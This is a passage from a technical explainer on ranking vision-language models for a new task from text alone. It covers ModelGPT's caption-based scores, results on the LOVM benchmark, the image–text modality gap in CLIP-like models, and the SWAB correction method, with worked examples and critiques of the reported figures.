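where Φ is the cumulative distribution of a standard Gaussian. A more confusing caption, with a lead of only 0.05 for the right class, would be correct about 71% of the time. The noise therefore turns a caption's lead over the wrong class into a probability, which lets caption accuracy vary between models that would all score 100% without it.

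The dog caption has a similarity of 0.936 with "dog" and 0.28 with "cat", so noise almost never changes its class. If both classes have the single synonym "animal", with the feature (0.8, 0.6), the scores are:

| Score | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Caption accuracy (expected) | average of 0.96 and 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Fisher criterion | "cat" and "dog" | 0.60 |
| Silhouette | average of 0.80 and 0.28 | 0.54 |
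| Dispersion | average of 0.96 and 0.936 | 0.948 |
| Synonym consistency | average of 0.80 and 0.96 | 0.88 |

### From scores to a prediction

The last step is a linear regression. For model *v* on dataset *d*, it predicts

$$p_{v,d} = w \cdot s_{v,d} + b$$

where the vector *s* contains the text scores and, in some versions, the model's zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet. The weights *w* and the constant *b* come from the reference datasets, where the true accuracies are known. They are the same for every model and every dataset.

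Suppose the fitted weights were 0.5 for ImageNet accuracy, 0.7 for dispersion and −0.7 for the silhouette score, with a constant of 0.2. If the VLM in the example has an ImageNet accuracy of 60%, its predicted accuracy on cats and dogs is

$$0.2 + 0.5 \times 0.60 + 0.7 \times 0.948 - 0.7 \times 0.54 \approx 0.79$$

ModelGPT repeats the calculation for every VLM in the zoo and ranks them by the result. Once the regression has been fitted, a new task requires only running text through each model's text encoder. Zohar and colleagues report that this was about seven times faster than evaluating the models on images, which took four days on the V100 graphics processor.

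### The LOVM benchmark

To fit and test the regression, Zohar and colleagues measured the zero-shot accuracy of 35 VLMs on 23 datasets. They chose these from the 87 VLMs then available in OpenCLIP, an open-source library. Most are versions of CLIP, and their image encoders are ResNets, vision transformers or ConvNeXts (a newer convolutional design). Four are versions of CoCa, a related model that can also write captions. They left out models such as BEiT that process images and text with a single shared encoder. The chosen models differ in size and in pretraining data, which ranges from OpenAI's own collection to one of about two billion web images with captions.

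The datasets have between 2 and 1,000 classes. Some contain everyday photographs, including ImageNet, Pets and the textures dataset. Others contain satellite images, retina scans, slides of possible tumour tissue or handwritten digits. Several involve unusual tasks for a classifier, such as counting objects, estimating how far away the nearest car is, or judging whether a sentence printed in an image is positive.

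The test leaves out one dataset at a time. To rank the models on Pets, for example, ModelGPT fits its regression to the 770 accuracies on the other 22 datasets. To predict a model's accuracy in percent, it also leaves out that model's results on every dataset, leaving 748 accuracies. The data contain less information than these counts suggest, because there are only 22 datasets from which to learn what makes one dataset harder than another.

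Zohar and colleagues evaluate the predictions by top-5 recall, by the τ that covers only models in both top fives, and by mean absolute error. Mean absolute error is the average distance between predicted and true accuracy, where 0.10 means ten percentage points. They report each measure for ordinary accuracy and for per-class recall, which averages the accuracies of the individual classes, so rare classes count as much as common ones.

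### How well it ranked the models

The table shows the results from the published proceedings. "Caption scores" are caption accuracy and caption F1.

| Inputs | Top-5 recall (accuracy) | τ (accuracy) | Error (accuracy) | Top-5 recall (per-class) | τ (per-class) | Error (per-class) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet accuracy | 0.452 | 0.177 | 0.220 | 0.504 | 0.186 | 0.228 |
| Caption scores | 0.226 | 0.058 | 0.176 | 0.252 | 0.058 | 0.182 |
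| Granularity scores | 0.252 | −0.014 | 0.144 | 0.270 | −0.014 | 0.141 |
| Caption + granularity | 0.252 | −0.014 | 0.144 | 0.270 | −0.014 | 0.141 |
| ImageNet + caption | 0.452 | 0.223 | 0.176 | 0.513 | 0.200 | 0.182 |
| ImageNet + granularity | 0.461 | 0.096 | 0.140 | 0.548 | 0.197 | 0.141 |
| All three | 0.461 | 0.096 | 0.140 | 0.548 | 0.197 | 0.141 |

Text scores alone are poor at picking the best models. The true top-five lists for 23 datasets have 115 places in total. Ranking models by ImageNet accuracy fills 52 of them correctly, ranking by caption scores fills 26, and a random ranking would fill about 16. One of the 23 datasets is ImageNet itself, where ranking by ImageNet accuracy is right by construction, but that method would still lead easily without it.

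Adding text scores to ImageNet accuracy barely helps. For ordinary accuracy, the result rises from 0.452 to 0.461, which amounts to one more correct model out of 115. For per-class recall, it rises from 0.504 to 0.548, or five more models. The paper describes this second gain as about 15%, but it is 9%.

Even these gains are optimistic because each row of the table is the best combination from its group, as the appendix shows. Zohar and colleagues tried all 127 combinations of the seven inputs. Some rows are identical because the same combination was best in more than one group. The row labelled "all three" contains no caption score, since the best combination for ranking by accuracy was ImageNet accuracy plus dispersion. A regression on all seven inputs has a top-5 recall of 0.426 and a τ of 0.046, both lower than for ImageNet accuracy alone.

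The full list of combinations includes 63 that add one or more text scores to ImageNet accuracy. Compared with ImageNet accuracy alone, only one of these had a higher top-5 recall for ordinary accuracy, six tied, and 56 were lower.

The τ column depends on very few datasets, because τ counts as 0 when the predicted and true top fives share fewer than three models. Caption scores average 0.058, with nonzero values on only two of the 23 datasets, object counting and textures. Adding caption scores to ImageNet accuracy raises the average τ from 0.177 to 0.223, but almost all of this gain comes from the flowers dataset, where the number of shared models rose from two to three and τ went from 0 to 1.

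A user would most want help on tasks where the general ranking fails. Choosing models by ImageNet accuracy missed all five of the best models on each of six datasets: retina scans, tumour slides, printed sentences and three distance-estimation tasks. On those datasets, choosing by caption scores found four of the 30 best models (five per dataset), about as many as choosing at random would.

The figures in the June 2023 preprint differ slightly from the published ones. The largest difference is in τ for the combination of all three kinds of input, which was 0.223 for ordinary accuracy in the preprint and is 0.096 in the proceedings. Caption scores used alone also depend on the particular captions. When Zohar and colleagues generated the text with a different version of GPT-3.5, top-5 recall for these scores rose from 0.226 to 0.357, or from 26 correct models to 41. Their conclusion that the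 choice of language model doesn't change their findings does hold for the combined methods, whose recall stayed between 0.45 and 0.47.

### Why text predicts accuracy better than rank

The text scores did better at predicting accuracy in percent. The granularity scores had an average error of 14.4 points, compared with 22.0 points for assuming that a model is as accurate on the target dataset as on ImageNet.

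That baseline is easy to beat because it doesn't use the reference datasets. It predicts the same accuracy for Pets as for estimating distances, where most VLMs do badly. But fitting a regression doesn't guarantee a better result. The regression's error was 22.2 points with only the silhouette score as input, 20.0 with only dispersion, and 14.4 with both.

Dispersion and the silhouette score may work well together because their difference has a clear meaning. Dispersion measures how close captions are to the right class, and the silhouette score measures how close they are to the nearest wrong one, so dispersion minus silhouette is how much closer captions are to the right class on average. In the cat and dog example, this margin is 0.948 − 0.54, or about 0.41. A task with very similar classes would have a smaller margin and would usually be harder for every VLM.

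A score that captures how hard a dataset is can therefore improve the accuracy predictions without improving the ranking. Split each text score into *g*_d, its average over all models on the dataset, and *h*_{v,d}, the amount by which model *v* differs from that average. When the regression compares models *v* and *u* on one dataset, the averages cancel:

$$p_{v,d} - p_{u,d} = w\cdot(g_d + h_{v,d}) - w\cdot(g_d + h_{u,d}) = w\cdot(h_{v,d} - h_{u,d})$$

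Only the differences between models can affect the ranking. Zohar and colleagues similarly conclude from their experiments that a rough estimate of how hard the dataset is matters most for predicting accuracy. ImageNet accuracy, which contains no information about the target dataset, added almost nothing to those predictions.

The average error also hides large differences between datasets:

| Dataset | Error of ImageNet accuracy | Error of granularity scores |
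|---|---|---|
| Distance to nearest car (KITTI) | 0.63 | 0.29 |
| Distances in a simulated maze (DMLab) | 0.62 | 0.23 |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 0.23 | 0.00 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.04 | 0.29 |
| Flowers | 0.01 | 0.45 |

The text scores help most on tasks where VLMs do far worse than on ImageNet, but on flowers they replace an almost perfect guess with one that is off by 45 points. A user can't tell in advance which case a new task resembles.

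The error of 0.00 on traffic signs is hard to believe as an average over 35 predictions, since it would mean predicting nearly every model's accuracy to within a point. The errors for single datasets may instead compare the average prediction with the average true accuracy, so that mistakes on individual models cancel out. If so, the 14.4 points mainly measure how well the method predicts a dataset's difficulty. Across all models and datasets, the predictions explained 55% of the variance in true accuracy (R² = 0.55).

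### What text scores cannot detect

None of the six text scores uses the image encoder, so two VLMs with the same text encoder get the same scores on every task, apart from the random noise. Replacing a VLM's image encoder with an untrained one would reduce its accuracy to chance but leave all six scores unchanged.

ImageNet accuracy is the only input that depends on the image encoder. If models A and B share a text encoder and have ImageNet accuracies *a*_A and *a*_B, the rest of the regression cancels:

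$$p_{A,d} - p_{B,d} = w_{\text{ImageNet}}\,(a_A - a_B)$$

With the invented weight of 0.5 and ImageNet accuracies of 60% and 50%, ModelGPT would predict a five-point lead for A on flowers, retina scans and every other dataset. For such a pair, ModelGPT can only reproduce the ImageNet ranking, which language-only selection is supposed to improve on.

Most VLMs have their own text encoder, trained together with the image encoder, so their text scores differ. These differences can be informative if a good text encoder usually comes with a good image encoder. Zohar and colleagues found that the average scores follow general properties of the model, such as its size and the amount of pretraining data. But ImageNet accuracy already largely reflects these properties, which may be one reason adding text scores to it helped so little.

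The scores also don't reflect changes in the images when the class names and description stay the same. CLIP's accuracy was 76.2% on ImageNet but 70.1% on ImageNet-v2, a newer set of test images for the same 1,000 classes. ModelGPT would predict the same accuracy for both. Zohar and colleagues tried seven ways of ranking ImageNet and four variants of it, including sketches and artistic renderings, by difficulty. The two text-based methods had a τ of 0.20 and 0.11, and the five image-based methods were all below zero. With only five datasets to rank, a τ this small could easily be chance.

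Zohar and colleagues suggest combining text scores with unlabelled images from the target task, and they advise testing the models directly if labelled images are available. *Will It Zero-Shot?* (Robbins, Liu and colleagues, 2026) builds on text-only comparisons by also generating synthetic images for the user's task. A score that uses these images depends on the image encoder, so it could distinguish between two VLMs that share a text encoder if the synthetic images resemble the real ones.

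## The modality gap and how it distorts text-derived scores

ModelGPT's text scores rely on the assumption that a caption's feature can stand in for that of a matching photograph. *Mind the Gap* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) found that CLIP places image and text features in separate regions of their shared space. The paper called this separation the modality gap and also found it in models that handle videos, medical images and amino-acid sequences.

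### How researchers measure the gap

The simplest measure is the distance between the average image feature and the average text feature. With *N* matching pairs of image features *x*ᵢ and text features *y*ᵢ, all scaled to length 1, it is

$$\lVert\Delta\rVert = \Big\lVert \frac{1}{N}\sum_i x_i - \frac{1}{N}\sum_i y_i \Big\rVert$$

For CLIP, Liang and colleagues measured a gap of 0.82 on 5,000 captioned photographs of everyday scenes from the COCO dataset. Individual pairs lie further apart, and *Diagnosing and Rectifying Vision Models using Language* (Zhang, HaoChen and colleagues, 2023) reports an average distance of 1.18 between a COCO image and its own caption. For vectors of length 1, the squared distance is 2 minus twice the cosine, so the cosine similarity of a matching pair is only about 0.30.

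CLIP can still classify images because zero-shot classification compares an image only with texts, which all lie on the far side of the gap. The gap causes errors when images and texts are ranked together. Sharma and Saxena (2026), in *One Geometry, Different Outcomes*, put both into one search index and searched for each query's match of the other kind. NDCG was only 0.0002 out of a possible 1, because items of the query's own kind ranked ahead of the right answer. Removing a single direction from the features raised it to 0.216. Across 23 combinations of encoder and dataset, that direction accounted for 94.4% to 99.9% of the squared distance between the average image features and the average text features.

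The plain distance is less suitable for comparing VLMs, because it ignores whether the pairs match and how widely each model spreads its features. Schrodi, Hoffmann and colleagues (2024), in *Two Effects, One Trigger*, therefore proposed a relative measure:

$$\text{RMG} = \frac{D_{\text{pair}}}{D_{\text{pair}} + D_{\text{within}}}$$

*D*_pair is the average distance between an image and its caption, and *D*_within is the typical distance between two images or two captions. A value of 0.5 means that an image is as far from its own caption as two random images are from each other.

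### Why the gap forms

Liang and colleagues trace the gap to how networks are initialized and how CLIP trains them. A network with random weights gives all its inputs similar features. In an untrained ResNet, the average cosine similarity between the features of two images was 0.99. The features form a narrow cone, and each random initialization produces a cone pointing in a different direction. A VLM has two encoders, so its image and text features start in different cones.

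Training then has little reason to bring the cones together. CLIP's contrastive loss compares each image in a batch with all the captions in the batch. For image *i* it is

$$\ell_i = -\log\frac{e^{x_i\cdot y_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{x_i\cdot y_j/T}}$$

where the temperature *T* sets how much a small difference in similarity counts. Lowering all of an image's similarities by the same amount leaves the loss unchanged. At CLIP's final temperature of 0.01, a matching caption with a similarity of 0.30 already has e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times the weight of a wrong one with 0.20. Raising the 0.30 towards 1 would gain almost nothing.

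To test this, Liang and colleagues moved CLIP's image and text features towards each other and recomputed the loss. It was lowest at the original gap of 0.82 and rose as the gap closed. The effect disappeared at higher temperatures. They also trained two small versions of CLIP from scratch. The gap grew from 1.19 to 1.30 with ordinary random initialization, and from 0.04 to 0.75 when they adjusted the initialization to remove the gap. Training can therefore create a gap by itself, though a smaller one.

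In *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning*, Mager, Nassar and Hansen (2026) removed more of the possible causes by giving two image encoders identical starting weights and training them on differently distorted copies of the same handwritten digits. The encoders still drifted 0.75 apart at a temperature of 0.01, but only 0.07 apart at 0.09. Their explanation is that the loss pushes each image away from wrong captions but never from other images, so moving all the images away from all the texts is an easy way to reduce the loss.

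Schrodi and colleagues attribute the gap to the data instead. A photograph contains far more than its caption mentions, and the image encoder has no information about which part the caption will describe. It can't match the pairs perfectly, so the remaining way to lower the loss is to push non-matching pairs apart. In tests on artificial digits, the gap shrank as the captions described more of the image, and with complete captions training closed even a large initial gap. Shortening real captions to a half or a quarter of their length widened the gap. This explanation is compatible with the two-encoder experiment, since random distortions also leave each digit with details that its partner lacks.

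VLMs differ in their temperature, captions and starting weights, so their modality gaps probably differ too. A large gap does not make a VLM bad, however. Mager and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on COCO with several losses, including their own, xNCE, which replaces some of the image–text comparisons with comparisons between two images or two texts.

| Loss | Gap | Zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
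| Standard | 0.88 | 51.9% |
| Standard, with extra terms that align pairs and spread features | 0.12 | 43.6% |
| xNCE, 1% mixing | 0.12 | 54.0% |
| xNCE, 50% mixing | 0.05 | 46.3% |
| Standard, temperature raised to 0.7 | 0.02 | 15.5% |

Two of the models have the same gap but differ by ten points in accuracy, and the model with the smallest gap is by far the worst. Schrodi and colleagues likewise found that among 98 VLMs, a larger gap went with slightly better performance. They attribute this to other factors, such as model size. When they controlled for those, a larger gap went with worse performance.

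### When the gap is harmless

The gap would not distort text scores if every image were offset from its caption in the same harmless way. Chowers, Barzelay and colleagues (2026) proved in *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?* that training can produce such a gap. If images and texts start as two tight, distant clusters, training first flattens each cluster along the line between them. If the loss from then on treats every image and every text as equally well matched overall, the embeddings stop moving along that line. The pairs line up in all other directions, and a constant offset remains.

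Zhang and colleagues had already used this picture to argue that captions can replace images. They proved that a linear classifier trained on image features, with a penalty on large weights, does equally well on text features if the offset is constant and orthogonal (at right angles) to the variation among the features. For zero-shot classification, the proof takes two lines. Let *d* be a caption's feature, *x* = *d* + *g* the feature of the matching image, and *t*₁ and *t*₂ the features of two class names, all of length 1 before adding *g*. Then

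$$x\cdot t_1 - x\cdot t_2 = d\cdot(t_1 - t_2) + g\cdot(t_1 - t_2)$$

$$\phantom{x\cdot t_1 - x\cdot t_2} = d\cdot(t_1 - t_2) \quad \text{if } g \perp (t_1 - t_2)$$

The same class scores higher for the image and for the caption, by the same margin. Dividing by the length of *x* to get cosine similarities changes the size of the margin but not its sign, so the predicted class stays the same.

Suppose the class features are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and a caption lies in the direction (0.7, 0.3, 0), which puts it in class 1. If the image is offset from the caption by (0, 0, *g*), the image's feature is (0.7, 0.3, *g*), which is still class 1 for any *g*. If the offset is (−0.3, 0.3, *g*), the image's feature is (0.4, 0.6, *g*), which is class 2.

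The average offset can hide this problem if the offset varies by class. The table adds a second class whose offset leans the other way.

| True class | Caption | Offset | Image | Caption's predicted class | Image's predicted class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.7, 0.3, 0) | (−0.3, 0.3, *g*) | (0.4, 0.6, *g*) | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | (0.3, 0.7, 0) | (0.3, −0.3, *g*) | (0.6, 0.4, *g*) | 2 | 1 |

The two offsets average to (0, 0, *g*), which looks harmless. Yet the VLM classifies every caption correctly and every image wrongly.

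Even an offset that leaves predictions unchanged makes them less stable. With *g* = 2, the cosine similarity between the class 1 image and its class name falls from 0.92 to 0.33, close to the value for real CLIP pairs, and the lead over class 2 falls from 0.53 to 0.19. If we added the noise that ModelGPT adds to captions (a standard deviation of 0.1) to both the caption and image features after scaling them to length 1, the caption would keep its class 99.99% of the time and the image 91% of the time. Chowers and colleagues found the same pattern in real VLMs, where moving the text features towards the images, in directions orthogonal to the differences between texts, made predictions more stable under noise without changing accuracy. A text score can't detect this difference between two VLMs, because it never compares text features with image features.

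### Real gaps are only roughly constant

Zhang and colleagues checked both conditions on CLIP. To test whether the offset is constant, they computed the cosine between each class's average offset and the overall average, which was 0.94 on COCO and 0.83 on ImageNet. Yi and colleagues compared the offsets of single ImageNet images with two averages and found a cosine of 0.68 with the average for the whole dataset and 0.85 with the average for the image's own class. The offset therefore varies by class.

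Even at a cosine of 0.83, an ImageNet offset, which has a length of about 1, has a part of length 0.56 perpendicular to the average. If that part pointed in a random direction among CLIP's 512 dimensions, it would typically shift the difference between the scores of two classes whose features are 1 apart by 0.56/√512, or about 0.025. At a temperature of 0.01, this changes the odds between the two classes by a factor of 12.

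The evidence that the gap is orthogonal is weaker than it looks. Zhang and colleagues computed the cosine between the gap and each image's deviation from the average image, and got 0.00 ± 0.06. But deviations from an average sum to zero, so the mean cosine would be near zero for almost any direction. Only the spread is informative, and random directions in 512 dimensions would have a spread of 0.044. The test also measures variation among images, whereas for zero-shot classification the gap must be orthogonal to the differences between class names.

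Schrodi and colleagues tested whether classes have the same neighbours in image features as in text features. For each kind of feature, they averaged the features of each class and ranked the other classes by closeness. If the two kinds differed only by a constant offset, the rankings would be identical. On CIFAR-100 and three subsets of ImageNet, about half of all pairs were in a different order, as expected if the rankings were unrelated. On the ten classes of CIFAR-10, the share was 34% for CLIP and 50% for SigLIP, a similar model trained with a different loss. Their measure counts distant classes as much as close ones, but classification errors mostly involve close ones.

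Sharma and Saxena provide the most direct test. They subtracted the average image position along the main gap direction *v* from every image. With *b* for that average position, the score of class *c* changes by

$$-\,b\,(v\cdot t_c)$$

On average over three encoders and five datasets, 27% of predictions changed. None would have changed if the gap were orthogonal to the differences between class names, because *v*·*t*_c would then be the same for every class. About 8% of images went from right to wrong and 6% from wrong to right, so accuracy fell only from 60.7% to 58.7%. The other changed predictions switched from one wrong class to another.

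The accuracy-preserving shift of Chowers and colleagues doesn't contradict this, because they first removed the part of the gap that isn't orthogonal to the text features. This also explains why earlier attempts to close the gap had mixed results. Liang and colleagues got their best accuracy on CIFAR-10 by widening the gap slightly (90.8%, up from 90.1%) and on satellite images by narrowing it (56.5%, up from 54.1%). *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) cites two studies in which narrowing the gap after training could lower performance.

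### Testing captions in place of images

Some information carries over from one kind of feature to the other. Zhang and colleagues trained a linear classifier on CLIP's image features to detect 80 kinds of object in COCO photographs, then tested it on caption features. Its macro F1, the F1 score averaged over the 80 kinds, fell from 67.9% to 54.3%. The predictions for an image and its caption agreed 96.4% of the time, though even a classifier with random weights agreed 86.4% of the time.

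Subtracting the average image from the images and the average text from the captions raised the F1 on captions to 61.7%. A constant offset therefore explains about half of the loss. Offsets that vary by class and incomplete captions may each account for some of the rest, since people rarely mention every object in a photograph.

Zhang and colleagues also asked whether text can be used to predict which groups of images a classifier gets wrong, such as waterbirds photographed on land. Over three datasets, the rank correlation between accuracy on text and accuracy on images was 0.65, 0.56 and 0.70. The correlations fell to 0.42, 0.08 and 0.63 with a single plain caption per group, scored as right or wrong. Estimates for individual groups could also be far off. For a classifier of simple shapes, the text-based estimate of accuracy on pink triangles was 50%, and the true figure was 99%.

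These results concern one classifier at a time, but model selection requires captions that rank different VLMs correctly. Yi and colleagues tested this with 43 VLMs on ImageNet. They compared each VLM's accuracy on captions like ModelGPT's with its accuracy on the real test images. They found that the two matched poorly and concluded that the captions were not effective substitutes for the images.

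They also ran LogME, H-score, LEEP and NCE on the captions. The table shows averages over the 23 datasets of the LOVM benchmark.

| Ranking method | Top-5 recall | τ |
|---|---|---|
| H-score on captions | 0.174 | 0.000 |
| NCE on captions | 0.235 | −0.014 |
| LEEP on captions | 0.161 | 0.014 |
| LogME on captions | 0.191 | −0.014 |
| ImageNet accuracy | 0.443 | 0.267 |

The four scores do slightly better than chance (about 0.12) and much worse than ranking the VLMs by ImageNet accuracy. The τ values add little, because this τ is 0 on any dataset where the two top fives overlap too little. A τ of ±1/3 on one dataset and 0 on the other 22 would give an average of ±0.014.

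Yi and colleagues blame the modality gap for these results, but the comparison can't confirm this because it doesn't include the same scores computed on real images. LogME is also limited here because it measures whether *some* linear rule can separate the captions by class, while a zero-shot classifier must use the rule given by the class names. A text encoder could get a high LogME score by perfectly separating captions about cats from captions about dogs, even if it placed the name "cat" in the wrong spot.

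### Other reasons captions fail

Text scores could fail even without a modality gap. One suggested reason is that they compare texts with texts, which CLIP never does in training. Mistretta, Baldrati and colleagues (2025) point out in *Cross the Gap* that two texts equally close to an image can lie anywhere on a sphere around it, so the loss does not directly control how similar they are to each other. If so, the similarity between a caption and a class name may mean little.

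Herzog and Wang (2026), in *Reevaluating the Intra-Modal Misalignment Hypothesis in CLIP*, dispute this kind of argument for pairs of images. A single text leaves an image free to move around a sphere, but many texts together pin it down. If *X*_T holds the features of as many independent texts as there are dimensions, and *S* holds their similarities to the images, then the image features are

$$X_I = X_T^{-1}\,S$$

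and the similarities between images follow from them. Swapping images and texts gives the same result for pairs of texts. Herzog and Wang also compared SigLIP with SigLIP2, whose training includes an additional objective for images alone. The two models had almost identical distributions of image–image similarity, which suggests that the missing objective isn't the problem. Their argument shows that text–text similarities are not arbitrary. It doesn't show that they predict how well a VLM classifies photographs.

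The captions may also be too easy a test. Zhang and colleagues note that texture and orientation are hard to describe in words, and a caption can't reproduce a blurred or half-hidden object. Herzog and Wang point out that image features also record background and style, so a cat photograph can lie closer to a dog photograph than to another cat photograph. Generated captions contain little of this variation. ModelGPT's random noise is the same for every VLM, so it can't show which VLM handles the variation best.

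The unused image encoder is probably the most important cause for ranking. An image's feature can be written as

$$x = d + \bar{g} + \delta_c + \eta$$

where *d* is the caption's feature, *ḡ* the average offset, δ_c the extra offset of class *c*, and η whatever is particular to that image. Text scores depend only on *d*. Correcting for the gap supplies estimates of *ḡ* and δ_c, but η, which depends on how consistently the encoder recognises different photographs of the same thing, is still missing.

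Suppose VLMs P and Q have the same text encoder and the same harmless offset, so that images of class 1 lie on average at (0.7, 0.3, *g*) and class 1 leads class 2 by an average of 0.4 before scaling. If the lead varies between images with a standard deviation of 0.2 in P and 0.8 in Q, P classifies 98% of the images correctly and Q only 69%. Both models get the same text scores, even after a perfect correction for the gap.

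The benchmark results suggest that this matters in practice. Ranking models by ImageNet accuracy, which tests the image encoder, gives a top-5 recall of 0.443, compared with 0.216 for a ranking fitted to text scores alone. SWAB corrects the captions for the gap, which raised the text-only recall from 0.216 to 0.371. Closing the gap may not explain all of that improvement, because SWAB estimates the offsets from real images in the reference datasets, which also carry information about the image encoder.

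## SWAB: correcting text-derived scores with data from other tasks

Without target images, a user can't measure how far a VLM's image features lie from its text features on the target task, but the reference datasets do have images. SWAB ("VLM Selection With gAp Bridging"), Yi and colleagues' method, measures two statistics on every reference class and transfers them to target classes with similar names. The first is the average offset between image and text features, which SWAB adds to the features of ModelGPT's captions before scoring them. The second is each VLM's rank on the class. These ranks give a second ranking of the VLMs, which SWAB combines with ModelGPT's.

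### The capability gap

The offsets are meant to correct for the modality gap, while the ranks address what Yi and colleagues call the capability gap, the difference between a model's general ranking and its ranking on a particular dataset. As evidence, they report that a model's best and worst ranks among 43 models differ by 38.86 places on average.

This figure overstates the gap. If the 43 models were ranked randomly on each dataset, the average difference would be about 39.3 places, almost the same. But the rankings are clearly not random. On average, the five models with the highest ImageNet accuracy include 44% of the true top five, compared with 12% for five models chosen at random.

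The gap is clearer in the results for single datasets. When Kwon and colleagues reran the benchmark, the top five models on ImageNet included all five of the best models on one satellite dataset and four of the five best on each of cars, textures and CIFAR-100. They included none of the five best on six datasets, among them the retina scans and tumour slides. These are the same six as in the LOVM paper.

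### Matching classes with optimal transport

SWAB needs to decide which reference classes are relevant to each target class. It turns all the class names into features with MPNet, a general-purpose text encoder, and computes the cosine similarity between each reference name *i* and each target name *j*. The cost of matching them is

$$c_{ij} = e^{\,1-\cos(i,\,j)}$$

which is 1 for identical names and higher for less similar ones.

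Optimal transport then finds the cheapest way to move weight from one list to another. Each of the *k*_S reference classes starts with a weight of 1/*k*_S, and each of the *k*_T target classes must receive 1/*k*_T. The plan γ, which states how much weight moves from each reference class to each target class, solves

$$\min_{\gamma \ge 0}\;\sum_{i,j}\gamma_{ij}\,c_{ij} \qquad \text{with} \qquad \sum_j \gamma_{ij} = \frac{1}{k_S}, \quad \sum_i \gamma_{ij} = \frac{1}{k_T}$$

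Suppose the target classes are "cat" and "dog" and the reference classes are "tiger", "wolf" and "horse", with these invented similarities:

| Reference class | Similarity to "cat" | Similarity to "dog" | Weight sent to "cat" | Weight sent to "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | 0.7 | 0.4 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Wolf | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Horse | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1/6 | 1/6 |

"Horse" is closer to "dog", but "cat" must receive a weight of 1/2 and "tiger" can supply only 1/3, so half of the weight of "horse" goes to "cat". The estimates for "cat" therefore come two thirds from "tiger" and one third from "horse".

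The example shows two side effects of these constraints. Every target class receives its full share of weight, even if no reference class resembles it. No reference class can supply more than *k*_T/*k*_S of a target class's estimate, however good the match. With two target classes and 100 reference classes, that limit is 2%, so each estimate averages at least 50 reference classes.

Yi and colleagues reduce this problem by discarding every reference class whose name has a similarity of 0.5 or less to every target name. This also makes the transport problem faster to solve.

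### Correcting the captions

For VLM *m* and reference class *i*, the offset is the average image feature minus the feature of the class name, with all features scaled to length 1:

$$g_{m,i} = \frac{1}{n_i}\sum_{x \in i}\frac{x}{\lVert x\rVert} - \frac{t_i}{\lVert t_i\rVert}$$

The estimated offset for target class *j* is the weighted average

$$\hat{g}_{m,j} = k_T\sum_i \gamma_{ij}\,g_{m,i}$$

where the factor *k*_T makes the weights add up to 1. SWAB adds this offset to the feature of every caption of class *j*, then computes ModelGPT's text scores from the shifted captions. The class-name features stay where they are.

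In the earlier ModelGPT example, "cat" had the feature (1, 0), "dog" had (0.6, 0.8), and the caption "A cat is catching a mouse" had (0.96, 0.28). The caption's similarity was 0.96 with "cat" and 0.80 with "dog". Suppose the same VLM has an offset of (−0.3, 0.3) for tigers and (−0.6, 0) for horses. The estimate for cats is then

$$\tfrac{2}{3}(-0.3,\;0.3) + \tfrac{1}{3}(-0.6,\;0) = (-0.4,\;0.2)$$

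and the caption moves to (0.56, 0.48). Its similarity is now 0.76 with "cat" and 0.98 with "dog", so the VLM gets it wrong. If the VLM really does place photographs of cats there, its caption accuracy should fall. If its cat photographs behave differently from its tiger and horse photographs, the correction has introduced an error.

The offset depends on the image encoder, so SWAB can give different text scores to two VLMs that share a text encoder, which ModelGPT can't do.

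Liang and colleagues shifted all of CLIP's image features by a single offset, whereas SWAB uses a separate offset for each class. SWAB also rescales each dimension of the image and text features to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 within each dataset. This centres both kinds of feature on zero, which should remove most of the offset that the classes share and leave mainly the part that varies by class.

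The last step is ModelGPT's linear regression, fitted to the reference datasets. Yi and colleagues correct each reference dataset's captions with offsets from the *other* reference datasets, even though its own images are available, so the regression learns from captions with the same kind of estimation error as the target's.

### Transferring the ranks

SWAB also ranks the VLMs by their accuracy on each reference class's images. It estimates a VLM's rank on a target class by summing its ranks on the reference classes, weighted by the transport plan, and then averages these estimates over the target classes to get the VLM's rank on the target dataset.

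Suppose a VLM ranks 3rd on tigers, 6th on wolves and 12th on horses. Its estimated rank is 2/3 × 3 + 1/3 × 12 = 6 for cats and 2/3 × 6 + 1/3 × 12 = 8 for dogs, with an average of 7. But 7 is also the plain average of 3, 6 and 12. This is no coincidence, because for ranks *r*ᵢ

$$\frac{1}{k_T}\sum_j\sum_i \gamma_{ij}\,r_i = \frac{1}{k_T}\sum_i r_i\sum_j\gamma_{ij} = \frac{1}{k_T k_S}\sum_i r_i$$

Each reference class must send out a total of exactly 1/*k*_S, whichever target classes receive it, so optimal transport as defined above does not affect the final ranks.

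Yi and colleagues don't mention this, but they report that a variant called partial optimal transport worked better for the ranks. It moves only 90% of the weight and leaves out the worst-matched 10%. In the example, the 0.1 left out comes from the horse's weight of 1/3, which lowers the VLM's estimated rank from 7 to 6.4. So in practice, this half of SWAB is close to a plain average of a model's ranks over the reference classes that pass the filter, with some of the worst matches left out.

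A VLM's rank on a single class is also a crude measure, since a VLM that labels every large animal a tiger gets all the tiger photographs right and ranks first on that class. Averaging over many classes reduces this problem, but the filter may leave only a few.

Finally, SWAB converts both sets of estimates to rankings and averages the two rankings. A VLM that comes 4th by the corrected text scores and 10th by the transferred ranks gets a combined value of 7.

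### Results and ablations

Yi and colleagues tested SWAB on the LOVM benchmark, adding four versions each of BLIP and BEiT-3 to the original 35 models. As before, τ covers only the models in both the predicted and the actual top five.

| Method | Top-5 recall | τ |
|---|---|---|
| Text scores only, original captions | 0.216 | 0.061 |
| Text scores only, corrected captions | 0.371 | 0.080 |
| ImageNet accuracy | 0.443 | 0.267 |
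| Average rank over all reference classes | 0.443 | 0.246 |
| ModelGPT | 0.446 | 0.270 |
| Transferred ranks only | 0.513 | 0.217 |
| SWAB without transferred ranks | 0.474 | 0.316 |
| SWAB without corrected captions | 0.487 | 0.296 |
| SWAB | 0.504 | 0.318 |

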